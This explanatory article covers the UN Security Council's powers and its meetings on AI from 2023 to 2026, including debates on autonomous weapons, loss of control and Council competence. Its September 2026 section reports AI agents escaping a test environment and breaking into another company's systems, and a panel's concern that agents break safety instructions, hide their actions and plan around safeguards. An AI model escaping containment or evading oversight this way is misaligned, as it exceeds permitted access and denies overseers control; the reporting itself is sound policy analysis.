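# The UN Security Council on autonomous weapons, AI arms races and terrorist misuse of AI

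## What the Security Council is and what it can do

The United Nations Security Council is the 15-member body to which the UN's member states have given primary responsibility for international peace and security. Most of its work is responding to particular wars and crises by sending peacekeepers, imposing sanctions and, rarely, authorising the use of force. Since July 2023 it has also held formal meetings on artificial intelligence (AI), where states have warned about weapons that pick their own targets, loss of human control over targeting and nuclear launch, arms races, and the use of AI by terrorists and criminals. How the Council could respond depends on rules that date from 1945 and the working habits that have developed around them.

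States have not agreed on a definition of AI. According to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), the UN generally uses the term for systems that people design and train to learn, solve problems, make predictions and decisions, and do tasks that seem to require something like human intelligence. (Security Council Report is an independent organisation in New York that follows the Council's work.) This includes software that recognises a tank in a photograph, chatbots, and newer AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps towards a user's goal. Older programs that only follow fixed instructions fit the definition less well, and some weapons that choose targets run on such programs, so autonomous weapons and AI overlap but are not the same. The lack of an agreed definition has not stopped the Council from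 meeting on AI, because its powers are usually understood to depend on the effects of an act, not the technology behind it.

### Members, presidency and veto

The Security Council's five permanent members are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms, five of them each year. An elected member cannot serve two terms in a row. Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia joined in January 2026, according to *Five countries elected to serve on UN Security Council* (2025), a notice from the UN's support office in Haiti (UNSOH). The other elected members are Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia, whose terms expire at the end of 2026.

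The presidency passes to a new member every month, in English alphabetical order. The president sets the programme of work, chairs the meetings and issues statements for the whole Council while still representing a government. UN Bahrain's *Bahrain Begins Term as Non-Permanent Member of the UN Security Council* (2026) calls this "wearing two hats". Much of the month's schedule is already set, because peacekeeping missions and sanctions come up for renewal on fixed dates. But the president may also organise additional meetings, as the Swiss government's site A Plus for Peace explained before Switzerland's turn in 2024. These meetings, which diplomats call signature events, matter a good deal for AI because the Council has no standing agenda item on technology and takes up the subject when a member, often that month's president, wants it to.

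Article 27 of the Charter of the United Nations, the organisation's founding treaty, sets the Council's voting rules. Each member has one vote. Procedural decisions need any nine votes. All other decisions need nine votes that include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", so any of the five permanent members can veto a draft by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself.

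Putting an item on the agenda is a procedural decision, which needs nine votes and cannot be vetoed. A permanent member that dislikes a subject therefore cannot use its veto to stop a meeting on it, but it can still veto a substantive resolution.

### Meetings and outcomes

At a briefing, Council members listen to UN officials or outside experts and then make their own statements. France chose this format for a ministerial meeting in September 2026 on the risks of the most advanced AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In an open debate, states from outside the Council may also speak, but not vote. South Korea's ambassador asked every speaker at the September 2025 open debate on AI to keep to three minutes so that as many states as possible could take part (Cha, *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the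 Permanent Representative*, 2025). This format is useful for finding out where governments stand but leaves little room for bargaining, which diplomats do in closed consultations and by email.

The third format is the Arria-formula meeting, an informal meeting that one or more Council members call, with no official record or outcome. It is named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who held the first one in 1992. Members use it when a subject is new or when they expect resistance to a formal meeting. Between late 2016 and the end of 2025, Council members held 23 meetings on technology, nearly two-thirds of them in this format. Security Council Report attributes this partly to political sensitivity.

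A formal meeting may end with a text, and often it does not.

| Outcome | Support it needs | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member | Binds all UN members where the Council decides something; elsewhere it recommends |
| Presidential statement | Agreement of all 15 members | Records a common position; in general places no legal duty on states |
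| No text | None | None, though the speeches stay on the official record |

Resolutions can bind states because, under Article 25, UN members agree "to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". No other UN body can bind the whole membership in this way. But not every part of a resolution is binding, and lawyers look at the verb to tell which parts are. A paragraph in which the Council "decides" that states shall do something normally creates an obligation, while one in which it "encourages" them to do something does not.

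A presidential statement is weaker than a resolution but in one respect harder to get, because any of the fifteen members, including the elected ones, can hold it up. In September 2026 members were preparing their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, and Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported tense talks over references to particular groups and new language on technology.

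### The powers in the Charter

The Council's authority rests on Article 24 of the UN Charter. In it, the UN's members give the Council primary responsibility for maintaining international peace and security, and agree that it acts on their behalf. The responsibility is not exclusive, so other UN bodies discuss war and weapons too. Article 24 also requires the Council to act in line with the UN's purposes and principles.

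Under Article 34, the Council may investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to friction between states, to determine whether its continuation is likely to endanger peace. The Council can do this before any fighting starts and without making an accusation. But the article does not by itself allow the Council to punish or compel anyone.

The Council's power to compel states starts with Article 39, under which it determines whether something threatens the peace or has already broken it, or whether a state has committed aggression, and then makes recommendations or decides on measures. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. Security Council Report describes the finding as fundamentally political rather than strictly legal, which gives members wide latitude. In 2014, they found that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was such a threat. Members may also decline to make the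 finding when the facts seem to call for it, and a permanent member can veto it.

Once the Council has made that finding, it can use Article 41 to impose measures that don't involve armed force. The article's examples are the partial or complete interruption of trade, transport and communications, and the breaking of diplomatic ties. The list is open-ended, and most modern sanctions, such as asset freezes, travel bans and arms embargoes, rest on this article. Article 42 covers the use of force by air, sea or land, including blockades. The Council can move to force without trying sanctions first if it considers that they "would be inadequate". Under the Charter, states were to provide troops to the Council through special agreements, but they never concluded any, so in practice the Council authorises willing governments to act.

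Council members need not specify which of these articles they are relying on when they adopt a text, and at times they have left it ambiguous, according to Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019).

### What the General Assembly and the Geneva talks do

The history of Article 26 explains why most work on weapons rules takes place outside the Council. The article makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans for a system to regulate armaments, which it has tried to do once. In 1947 it set up a commission to make proposals for reducing conventional arms. The Soviet Union wanted immediate reductions, while the United States would support them only once an effective system of collective security was in place. The Soviet Union withdrew from the commission in 1950 over who should represent China, and the Council dissolved it in 1952. According to the Security Council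 Report handbook, the Council has since played no substantive role in regulating armaments under Article 26, and there has been little attempt to revive the article.

The General Assembly fills part of the gap. All 193 UN members belong to it, each with one vote and none with a veto. It may discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter, including disarmament. On peace and security it can only make recommendations, which need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. If a question requires action, the Assembly must refer it to the Council, and it may not make recommendations on a dispute that the Council is handling unless the Council asks.

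That leaves the General Assembly well placed for slow, general work. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI. In August 2025, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it settled the terms for a scientific panel of 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its findings. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council in November 2026 that the dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Council can offer neither, because it has only fifteen seats, ten of which change hands every two years, and no scientific body of its own on AI.

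The other forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its parties meet in Geneva, and in 2016 they established a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's early work produced guiding principles in 2018 and 2019, which Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, named as one of the starting points for wider rules. CCW states examine a type of weapon in general, ask how the law of armed conflict applies to it and consider what new rules it needs. They proceed by consensus, so a single state can hold up the result, and a new protocol would bind only the states that accept it. The Council, by contrast, usually responds to a particular situation, and it can act within days and bind states that never agreed to the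 measure. It has rarely laid down general rules, but it did so in Resolution 1373 of 2001, which obliges every state to act against the financing of terrorism.

### One meeting from concept note to outcome

Switzerland held the presidency in October 2024 and wanted the Council to look ahead to developments in science and technology, including AI. It had been preparing for this since at least May, when it held an Arria-formula meeting on science and peace. On 26 August, while Council members were visiting Geneva, specialists briefed them on AI, quantum technologies, synthetic biology and neurotechnology, according to Security Council Report's *October 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024).

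On 1 October members adopted the month's programme, which included the Swiss meeting. Switzerland's letter of the same date, cited in the official record (UN Security Council, 2024), contained the concept note, a short paper in which a presidency explains a meeting's purpose and puts questions to the speakers. One of Switzerland's questions was what decisions the Council should take now to reduce the risks of future discoveries. A concept note is not binding, and other members do not have to approve its wording.

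On 4 October Switzerland circulated a draft presidential statement. Members met once in person and continued by email. Switzerland then used the silence procedure, under which a draft counts as agreed unless somebody objects before a deadline. Members objected three times. According to Security Council Report's *Anticipating the Impact of Scientific Developments on International Peace and Security* (2024), the first draft invited the Secretary-General to take scientific advances into account in conflict prevention and mission planning, and to brief the Council on them every year, but that paragraph was removed at one member's request. References to international humanitarian law, human rights law and the ethical use of science were also removed at one member's request, leaving a general mention of international law.

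The Council adopted the statement on 21 October, the day of the meeting, and United Nations (2024) reported the decision as unanimous. In the final text, members pledged to consider scientific advances more systematically. Without the annual briefing, however, the text did not oblige them to return to the subject on any particular date.

A text can also fail much earlier. According to Security Council Report, Estonia drafted a presidential statement on cybersecurity in 2021 and consulted the other members one by one. Members generally supported its aims but disagreed over how international law applies. Some also worried about interfering with talks in the General Assembly, and Estonia dropped the idea.

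Security Council Report does not name the member or members behind the deletions from the Swiss draft, and under the rule for presidential statements it makes no difference whether they were permanent. It would have mattered if Switzerland had put the same paragraphs into a draft resolution. A permanent member could have defeated that draft alone by voting against it, while an elected member would have needed six others to join it in voting no or abstaining to keep the draft below the required nine votes.

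## What the Council has discussed and adopted on AI

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. By the end of November 2026 it had held three more, along with formal meetings on wider subjects in which AI was a major topic. It has not adopted a text on AI itself. The closest it has come is the presidential statement on science that Switzerland negotiated in October 2024, so the table of formal meetings below includes it.

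| Date | Called by | Subject | Briefers | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Opportunities and risks of AI for peace and security | António Guterres; Jack Clark (Anthropic); Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | None |
| 21 October 2024 | Switzerland | Effect of scientific developments on peace and security | Robin Geiss, Jocelyne Bloch, Grégoire Courtine, Amin Awad | Presidential statement |
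| 19 December 2024 | United States | AI and peace and security | Guterres; Yann LeCun (Meta); Fei-Fei Li (Stanford) | None |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | AI and peace and security (open debate) | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal); Yejin Choi (Stanford) | None |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Safety risks of the most advanced AI | Bengio; Sam Altman (OpenAI); Dario Amodei (Anthropic); Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) | None reported |
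| 24 November 2026 | Latvia, as president | Conflict resolution in a time of rapid technological change (open debate) | Guterres | None reported |

Members also discussed AI at two Arria-formula meetings, in December 2023 and April 2025, and at an informal dialogue in September 2026.

### The first meeting and its follow-up

The United Kingdom convened a Council meeting on AI during its July 2023 presidency, less than eight months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. James Cleverly, then the foreign secretary, presided. The meeting's title included "opportunities and risks", which allowed speakers to raise almost any issue related to AI.

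Guterres proposed a new UN body on AI, modelled on agencies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a binding treaty by 2026 against autonomous weapons that work without human control. He also urged states to agree that humans must always keep control of nuclear weapons. Most of this was outside the Council's usual work. States would have to negotiate the treaty, and the General Assembly would normally create a new UN body. He asked the Council itself, more vaguely, to lead the way towards common measures for transparency and oversight.

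Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told members that AI threatens peace because people can misuse it and it is unpredictable, according to the meeting summary in the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*. A system that improves our understanding of biology can also help someone build a biological weapon, and after release people find uses that nobody expected. Clark wanted investment in reliable ways to test AI systems and warned that without them the world could hand its future to a few companies. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that current systems process information without real understanding, so people can't trust them as responsible agents that help make decisions. He also saw a risk of human extinction from AI in both the near and long term.

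Many Council members wanted to keep human decision-making in autonomous weapons systems, and Ecuador rejected the militarisation of AI. Ghana also warned against autonomous weapons, but praised the UN mission in Libya for using AI to find out how Libyans reacted to policies. China called AI a double-edged sword. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wanted states to agree on rules while companies and governments were still willing to cooperate, and asked for ways to stop AI tools from promoting hatred and falsehoods.

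That last concern became the subject of the next meeting. In December 2023, the final month of their Council terms, Albania and the UAE organised an Arria-formula meeting on how AI affects hate speech, disinformation and misinformation. (Disinformation is false information that someone spreads on purpose, while misinformation may be an honest mistake.)

### The October 2024 statement on science

The Security Council meeting that Switzerland held in October 2024 was about science in general. The Council's record lists four briefers: Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute; Jocelyne Bloch and Grégoire Courtine, who work in the life sciences in Lausanne; and Amin Awad of DCAF, a Geneva centre that studies how states govern their armies and police. None came from an AI company or a computer science department.

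The statement that members adopted that day (S/PRST/2024/6) affirms, according to Security Council Report, that scientific developments must comply with international law and the Charter's aims and principles. It recognises that science and technology can help the UN's work, and that new capabilities may arrive faster when separate scientific fields converge, bringing both promise and risk. It also stresses international cooperation and help for countries that have fallen behind, and takes note of the General Assembly's work.

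The Council's one commitment about its own conduct, to take scientific advances into account more systematically, is weak. The yearly briefing was cut from the draft, so there is no regular reporting on technology that anyone could use to check whether the Council keeps this commitment. The loss of the reference to international humanitarian law also matters, because those rules are the most relevant to AI in targeting. A state that wants to argue about targeting can cite little from this statement beyond a general reminder that international law applies.

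The statement still has some value. Security Council Report reads it as a sign that all members, including the five permanent ones, agree that scientific and technological developments deserve more systematic attention when they affect peace and security. Diplomats also reuse wording from earlier texts, because a government finds it awkward to object to a sentence it has already accepted. A Council president who wants another meeting on technology can now quote the statement.

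In March 2026 Security Council Report called the statement the only text that the Council had adopted on technology as a subject of its own. That still appears to be true. Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Technologies* lists no other presidential statement, and news reports of the September and November 2026 meetings mention no new text. The Council has, however, often mentioned technology in texts on other subjects. In 2021, for example, it recognised technology as a potential "force multiplier" for UN peacekeeping, as Global Issues noted, and the September 2026 draft on terrorism also mentioned technology.

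### From the American briefing to the first open debate

In December 2024, the United States convened the second formal meeting on AI, with Secretary of State Antony Blinken presiding. As in 2023, the briefers were the Secretary-General, someone from a large AI developer and an academic.

On 4 April 2025, Greece, France and South Korea, together with several states from outside the Council, held the next meeting, an informal Arria-formula discussion of how to use "safe, inclusive, trustworthy AI" to maintain peace. Its title treated AI mainly as a tool, whereas the subject Albania and the UAE had chosen sixteen months earlier was purely a danger.

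South Korea made AI the main event of its September 2025 presidency. According to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it first planned a briefing but then held an open debate, the Council's first on AI. President Lee Jae Myung chaired the debate. One stated aim was to consider what role the Council might play, both in using AI and in reducing its risks. At the meeting, Russia questioned whether AI as a general theme fell within the Council's mandate.

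The United Nations' transcript, *Open debate of the Security Council on "Artificial intelligence"*, includes briefings by two academics who saw the problem differently. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, among the world's most cited computer scientists, described three risks: a few companies or countries gaining too much power, malicious use, and AI systems that stop doing what people intend. He said the last of these could, at the extreme, lead to an irreversible loss of human control over AI. He did not claim this was likely, but asked states to prepare for such outcomes "even if their probability is small", because scientists did not yet know how to build systems that reliably follow instructions.

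He also told the Council that states that do not trust each other will need a way to verify that the others are keeping an agreement, as they do with nuclear weapons, and that researchers were still developing the hardware and software for this. Such verification is important to most of the agreements that speakers have since proposed, because a state that stops work on a dangerous system needs some assurance that its rivals have stopped too.

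Yejin Choi of Stanford University was more concerned about who gets to build AI. She pointed out that a handful of companies in a few countries make the most advanced models, and that leading models work less well in many languages other than English. She wanted shared public computing resources and research on smaller systems that learn from less data. Guterres also asked for help for countries without the means to develop AI. He repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which he now hoped to see "by next year".

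The debate produced no Council text. Instead, four members issued a joint statement on 31 December 2025. Members can publish such a statement without anyone else's consent, but it expresses only the views of the governments that sign it, so a later Council president cannot quote it as agreed language.

### September 2026: loss of control

The Council discussed AI twice in September 2026. On 2 September, members held an informal interactive dialogue, a private meeting with invited speakers that leaves no official record. They discussed practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts, according to *Aware but Unwired*, a report by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

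Three weeks later, while ministers were in New York for the General Assembly, France convened the briefing that has drawn the most attention so far, formally titled "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Security Council Report, described it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio was to speak first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI in person and then Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face by video, according to *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

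Events that summer explain the meeting's subject and choice of speakers. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had also reported that its models had reached other organisations' real systems during tests. Bengio now co-chaired the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Two days before the meeting, the panel had published its first brief, which was about the Hugging Face incident.

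The brief uses "loss of control" to mean a situation where people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio on three conditions that could lead to it: the system has a goal its developers did not want, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. He said all three had come together in the summer incident.

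Misuse is different because a person intends the harm. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers because a criminal told it to, the agent is under control and the problem is the criminal. If a company told the agent to stay inside a test environment and it broke into the hospital's computers anyway, nobody misused it, and the problem is that it did not follow its instructions. Both problems can occur together if someone releases an agent to attack one target and then cannot stop it from attacking others.

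Loss of control also differs from the lack of human control that states complain about in autonomous weapons. Such a weapon may work exactly as designed, with no person approving each attack, and its commander may still be able to switch it off. In that case, states are objecting to the design rather than to a failure to follow commands.

People stopped the agents that summer, so the incident was not a lasting loss of control. The panel's brief separates what happened from what more capable agents might do later, and does not predict a severe loss of control. But the outcome did not reassure the panel. It found that poor basic cybersecurity was partly to blame, and was more worried that training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better security at the companies would address the first problem but might not address the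 second, because an agent that understands a safeguard may be able to plan around it.

Bengio spoke more bluntly to the Council than he had a year before. He told ambassadors that the agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged that many people suspect AI companies of talking about danger as marketing, but said that independent experts had validated the evidence. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition forces them to go fast.

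He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). At present, one company may report an event as an incident while another treats a similar event as a failed test, so a government cannot tell whether such events are becoming more common.

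Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them (get them to pursue the goals people intend), monitor them and keep them safe. He supported common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of the most advanced systems, rapid incident reporting, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of essential services to warn each other. Amodei named misuse and loss of control as the two major risks. He said loss of control would become a danger if AI capabilities grew faster than developers' ability to control them. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and with methods that let states assess advanced systems for themselves.

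The briefers agreed on a good deal, particularly on measuring and reporting. But three of the four run AI companies, and these standards would apply to their products. Altman's principle also leaves open who would judge whether a company's evidence is strong enough. It would change little if the company decided, but would work much like a licence if a government or an international body did.

The governments disagreed more. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, wanted states to write rules together within the UN, and said that the ability to understand and control AI's risks must keep pace with its capabilities (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report). The British foreign secretary, Miliband, asked for more transparency from AI companies and better preparation against accidents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser,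 said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that human control of AI comes first, but wanted each state to set its own controls and any international dialogue to be between governments. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for giving development and security equal weight.

These positions help explain why reports of the meeting mention no text. The Council might have accepted a sentence in a presidential statement saying that humans must keep control of AI, since Russia and France both said this. A sentence about who should set the rules would have been much harder to agree on, because France wanted common rules under the UN and Russia wanted national ones.

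### The debates of October and November 2026

In October and November the Council discussed technology as part of long-standing subjects. On 29 October it held an open debate on new technology and the safety of shipping. Global Issues reported that cheap drones, autonomous vessels and cyberattacks are changing the threats to sea lanes. Members discussed how similar technologies might also protect crews and cargo. Greece, which has one of the world's largest merchant fleets, held the presidency that month.

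Latvia held the presidency in November, so it probably called the open debate of 24 November on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Guterres, the main speaker, warned about the use of AI in targeting and about AI-driven falsehoods. Xinhua reported him saying that parties that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace. He also said that the companies that build AI must be held accountable, and compared them with the makers of aircraft and medicines. For the most advanced systems, he asked for common baselines, shared methods of evaluating risk and independent oversight.

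Fu Cong gave the most direct answer to the question in the debate's title. He said that technology has greatly shortened the time between receiving information and acting on it, according to Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026). He concluded that governments in a crisis must deliberately leave room for diplomacy. If one side's systems recommend a strike within minutes, a mediator who needs two days to arrange a call may be too late, even if both sides preferred to talk.

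India, which is not a Council member, called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict and told members that AI analysis and satellite images could help the UN anticipate crises (Deccan Chronicle, *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts*, 2026).

On 18 November, a new informal expert group of the Council on technology, peace and security met for the first time. This was a smaller change than the speeches that month, but it may last longer. Security Council Report had recommended such a group in March, to give members more continuous work on the subject than one-off meetings allow. The Council already has informal expert groups on the protection of civilians and on women, peace and security, which bring diplomats together with UN specialists but take no decisions.

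The group addresses part of a complaint made in September by the Center on International Cooperation. The centre argued that the Council was well aware of AI but poorly equipped to handle it, partly because it had no structured access to technical expertise. It also judged that the permanent members did not agree enough to set up a formal committee on AI. An informal group avoids that obstacle, but members don't have to use what they learn there when they negotiate on a particular war. The centre listed as a separate gap that AI does not come up consistently when the Council discusses individual countries.

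### How the discussion changed between 2023 and 2026

The Council's discussions of AI have become more specific. In July 2023 speakers at a single meeting covered disinformation, weapons, surveillance, development and extinction. In September 2026 the Council spent a ministerial briefing mainly on the safety of the most advanced systems, and over the next two months it discussed technology in relation to shipping and mediation. Speakers had raised loss of control before 2026. Zeng spoke of extinction in 2023, and Bengio described systems beyond anyone's control in 2025. In 2026, however, Bengio could point to an incident at a named company, and the head of the company whose systems the agents had broken into also spoke.

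The speakers have become more senior too. Anthropic sent a co-founder in 2023 and its chief executive in 2026. Bengio spoke as an independent professor in 2025 and a year later as co-chair of a scientific panel that the General Assembly had created, which gave his account more official standing. Guterres spoke at every formal AI meeting from 2023 to 2025, but the four briefers listed for September 2026 all came from outside the UN Secretariat.

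The Council has also been more likely to hold formal meetings on AI than on technology in general. Three of its five AI meetings up to the end of 2025 were formal, compared with little more than a third of all its technology meetings since 2016. The numbers are small, but governments seem to have been more willing to discuss AI on the record than cyberattacks, where a meeting can quickly turn into one member accusing another.

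In more than three years of meetings, the Council has not adopted a resolution or a presidential statement on AI, and its one text on technology dates from a meeting about science in general. Progress has also been slow outside the Council. In 2023 Guterres asked states to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but in November 2026 he was asking them to start negotiations.

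## Whether AI is a matter for the Council

Security Council members have become more aware of how AI could affect peace and security, but they disagree about the Council's role, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Part of the confusion comes from not distinguishing the Council's powers to discuss a subject, to find that something threatens the peace, and to impose duties on all states. An argument that justifies a meeting may fall well short of justifying a binding rule.

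| Power | Votes needed | Example outside AI | Use on AI by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss a subject | Nine, with no veto possible | Debates on small arms since 1999 | Four formal meetings |
| Find a threat to the peace | Nine, and no permanent member against | Ebola outbreak, 2014 | None |
| Impose duties on all states | The same, for a text that "decides" something | Resolution 1373 on terrorist financing; resolution 1540 on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups | None |

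### The argument for Council competence

The case for a Council role has five steps, and Security Council Report supplied the legal material for most of them in its March 2026 study:

1. The Charter's rules on peace and security apply whatever technology people use.
2. The Council decides for itself what threatens the peace.
3. It has treated an epidemic as such a threat, so a threat need not involve weapons.
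4. AI can have effects on that scale.
5. The Council may therefore act on AI.

There is firm legal support for applying the UN Charter's rules on force to AI weapons. The Charter bans the threat or use of force without naming any weapon. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that the rules on force apply "to any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed". It was advising on nuclear weapons, which nobody had tested when states signed the Charter in June 1945. Some lawyers also read "other means of communication" in the article on sanctions as covering digital networks. They are less sure that the Council could authorise a cyberattack, because the article on military action mentions only air, sea and land forces.

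But a technology-neutral Charter also limits the argument. If effects determine what threatens the peace, AI as such is no more a threat than chemistry is. The first step supports Council action on what somebody does with AI, or on what an AI system does, but it doesn't support a finding that the technology in general is a threat to the peace.

The second step is hard to challenge on legal grounds, since the Charter gives no court the power to overturn the Council's finding. Most objections to it concern whether the Council would be wise or fair to use its discretion.

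The Ebola precedent is narrow. In resolution 2177 the Council found that the "unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" was a threat to international peace and security. The finding covered one outbreak already under way in particular countries, not viruses in general, and the Council called on states to help rather than ordering them to. Six years later, in resolution 2532, it described COVID-19 only as "likely to endanger" peace, the weaker phrase that the Charter uses for disputes and situations the Council may investigate. COVID-19 killed far more people than Ebola, so the size of a disaster does not alone determine how the Council describes it.

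The fourth step depends on facts about AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued in September 2026 that AI falls within the Council's remit because it gives more people access to expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Bengio told the same meeting that AI working outside human control was a danger that "none can contain alone", as quoted in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Both are claims about what AI could do. The incidents that members heard about that month were computer break-ins, which were far less serious than an epidemic that killed thousands.

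Supporters can reply that a threat is by definition something that has not fully happened yet. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 to address the danger that terrorists might obtain weapons of mass destruction, and it did not wait for an attack. Security Council Report also argues for acting early because the risks of a new technology may become clear only once people use it widely, when they are harder to contain. This reply is good when members can describe a specific danger, such as an AI model that helps somebody make a biological weapon, but poor when they can only name "AI" as the danger.

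Critics also point out that a general technology is not a "situation". Article 34, on investigations, covers disputes and situations, which have parties, a place and a date, and AI has none of these. But Article 34 limits only what the Council may investigate. Nothing in the Charter confines its meetings to situations, and Article 39 uses the word "threat". The Council has also made findings about worldwide problems, including terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In each case it named a kind of conduct that states could forbid, and a binding resolution on AI would have to do the same.

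### Russia's objection

Russia has questioned the Council's role since the first AI meeting in July 2023. *Statement by Chargé d'Affaires of the Russian Federation Dmitry Polyanskiy* calls attempts to link AI in general to threats to peace "somewhat far-fetched". Polyanskiy argued that experts first had to identify the risks, which might take years, and that specialised forums had already begun this work. He also told members that he had put the question to an AI system and that its answer supported his position. But the answer he read out listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible threats, which gives some support to the opposing view.

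In December 2024 Russia opposed treating AI as a separate subject in the Council, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, explained its position more fully in September 2026, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026) reported. He said Western states predominate in the Council and would use it to impose their own approach to AI, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats to be heard properly. He wanted the General Assembly's new Global Mechanism on cybersecurity to handle AI-assisted computer attacks, and the CCW expert group in Geneva to handle military uses. He added that Russia did not object in principle to talks on AI and international peace, so long as they were between governments, open to all and based on consensus.

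Repkin is partly right about representation. Counting China, eight of the Council's fifteen members in 2026 came from Africa, Asia and Latin America, while those regions have about seven in ten of the UN's members. But "predominate" is too strong, because the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Denmark, Greece and Latvia together have six votes, three short of the nine needed to put an item on the agenda.

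His point about duplication is strongest for autonomous weapons, which the Geneva group has worked on for a decade. It is weaker elsewhere, because the Global Mechanism deals with how states use information technology, and the UN's scientific panel and yearly dialogue on AI cover only non-military matters. None of these forums covers a case in which a company loses control of an AI agent and one government mistakes the agent's actions for an attack by another. Security Council Report found that states have discussed cybersecurity in expert groups since 2004 but have no process of similar standing for AI and security.

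Russia's conduct also weakens its case. It accepted the Council's October 2024 statement on science. In September 2025 Polyanskiy told the Council that an AI race might "cause existential risks, like the arms race", according to TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*. If he is right, it is hard to see why the body responsible for peace should not discuss such a race. Russia also does not always insist on consensus. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI over Western opposition, according to a Russian diplomat cited in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the state outlet Sputnik.

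Brazil's more moderate position is easier to defend. In 2023 Brazil told the Council to stay vigilant and be ready to respond to incidents involving AI, but warned against treating the whole subject as a security problem. Most uses of AI have nothing to do with war, and a government that wants help building computer systems for hospitals gains little if the main UN discussion takes place among the Council's fifteen members.

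The United States objects to common rules on AI in any forum, whereas Russia mainly objects to the Council as the forum. In September 2025 the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, noted the change of tone from the year before. A year later Kratsios told members that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

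### Who would write the rules

Many governments welcome debates in the Council but do not want it to make rules. During the Council's 2024 debate on cybersecurity, Egypt said members should not use the Council as "a legislative body", and Switzerland, then an elected member, said that developing rules was the General Assembly's job. China told the Council's December 2024 meeting on AI that it opposed rules drawn up by a small number of countries. The objection to Council rule-making is stronger for AI because two permanent members, the United States and China, are also the leading AI powers.

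The five permanent members can't legislate alone, since they need at least four elected members to reach nine votes. This limits what they can put into a resolution, but it does little to stop them from blocking enforcement against themselves. Suppose the Council obliged every state to stop companies from releasing models that help people make biological weapons. The duty would fall most heavily on the United States and China, and either could veto sanctions against itself for ignoring it. Brazil or Egypt would be bound by the same rule but would have no veto to block sanctions.

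The objection applies to general rules, not to meetings, and it is much weaker against measures that deal with a particular attack. At present the Council also looks more likely to be deadlocked than to overreach, because the Russian and American positions leave little room for a binding text on AI in general.

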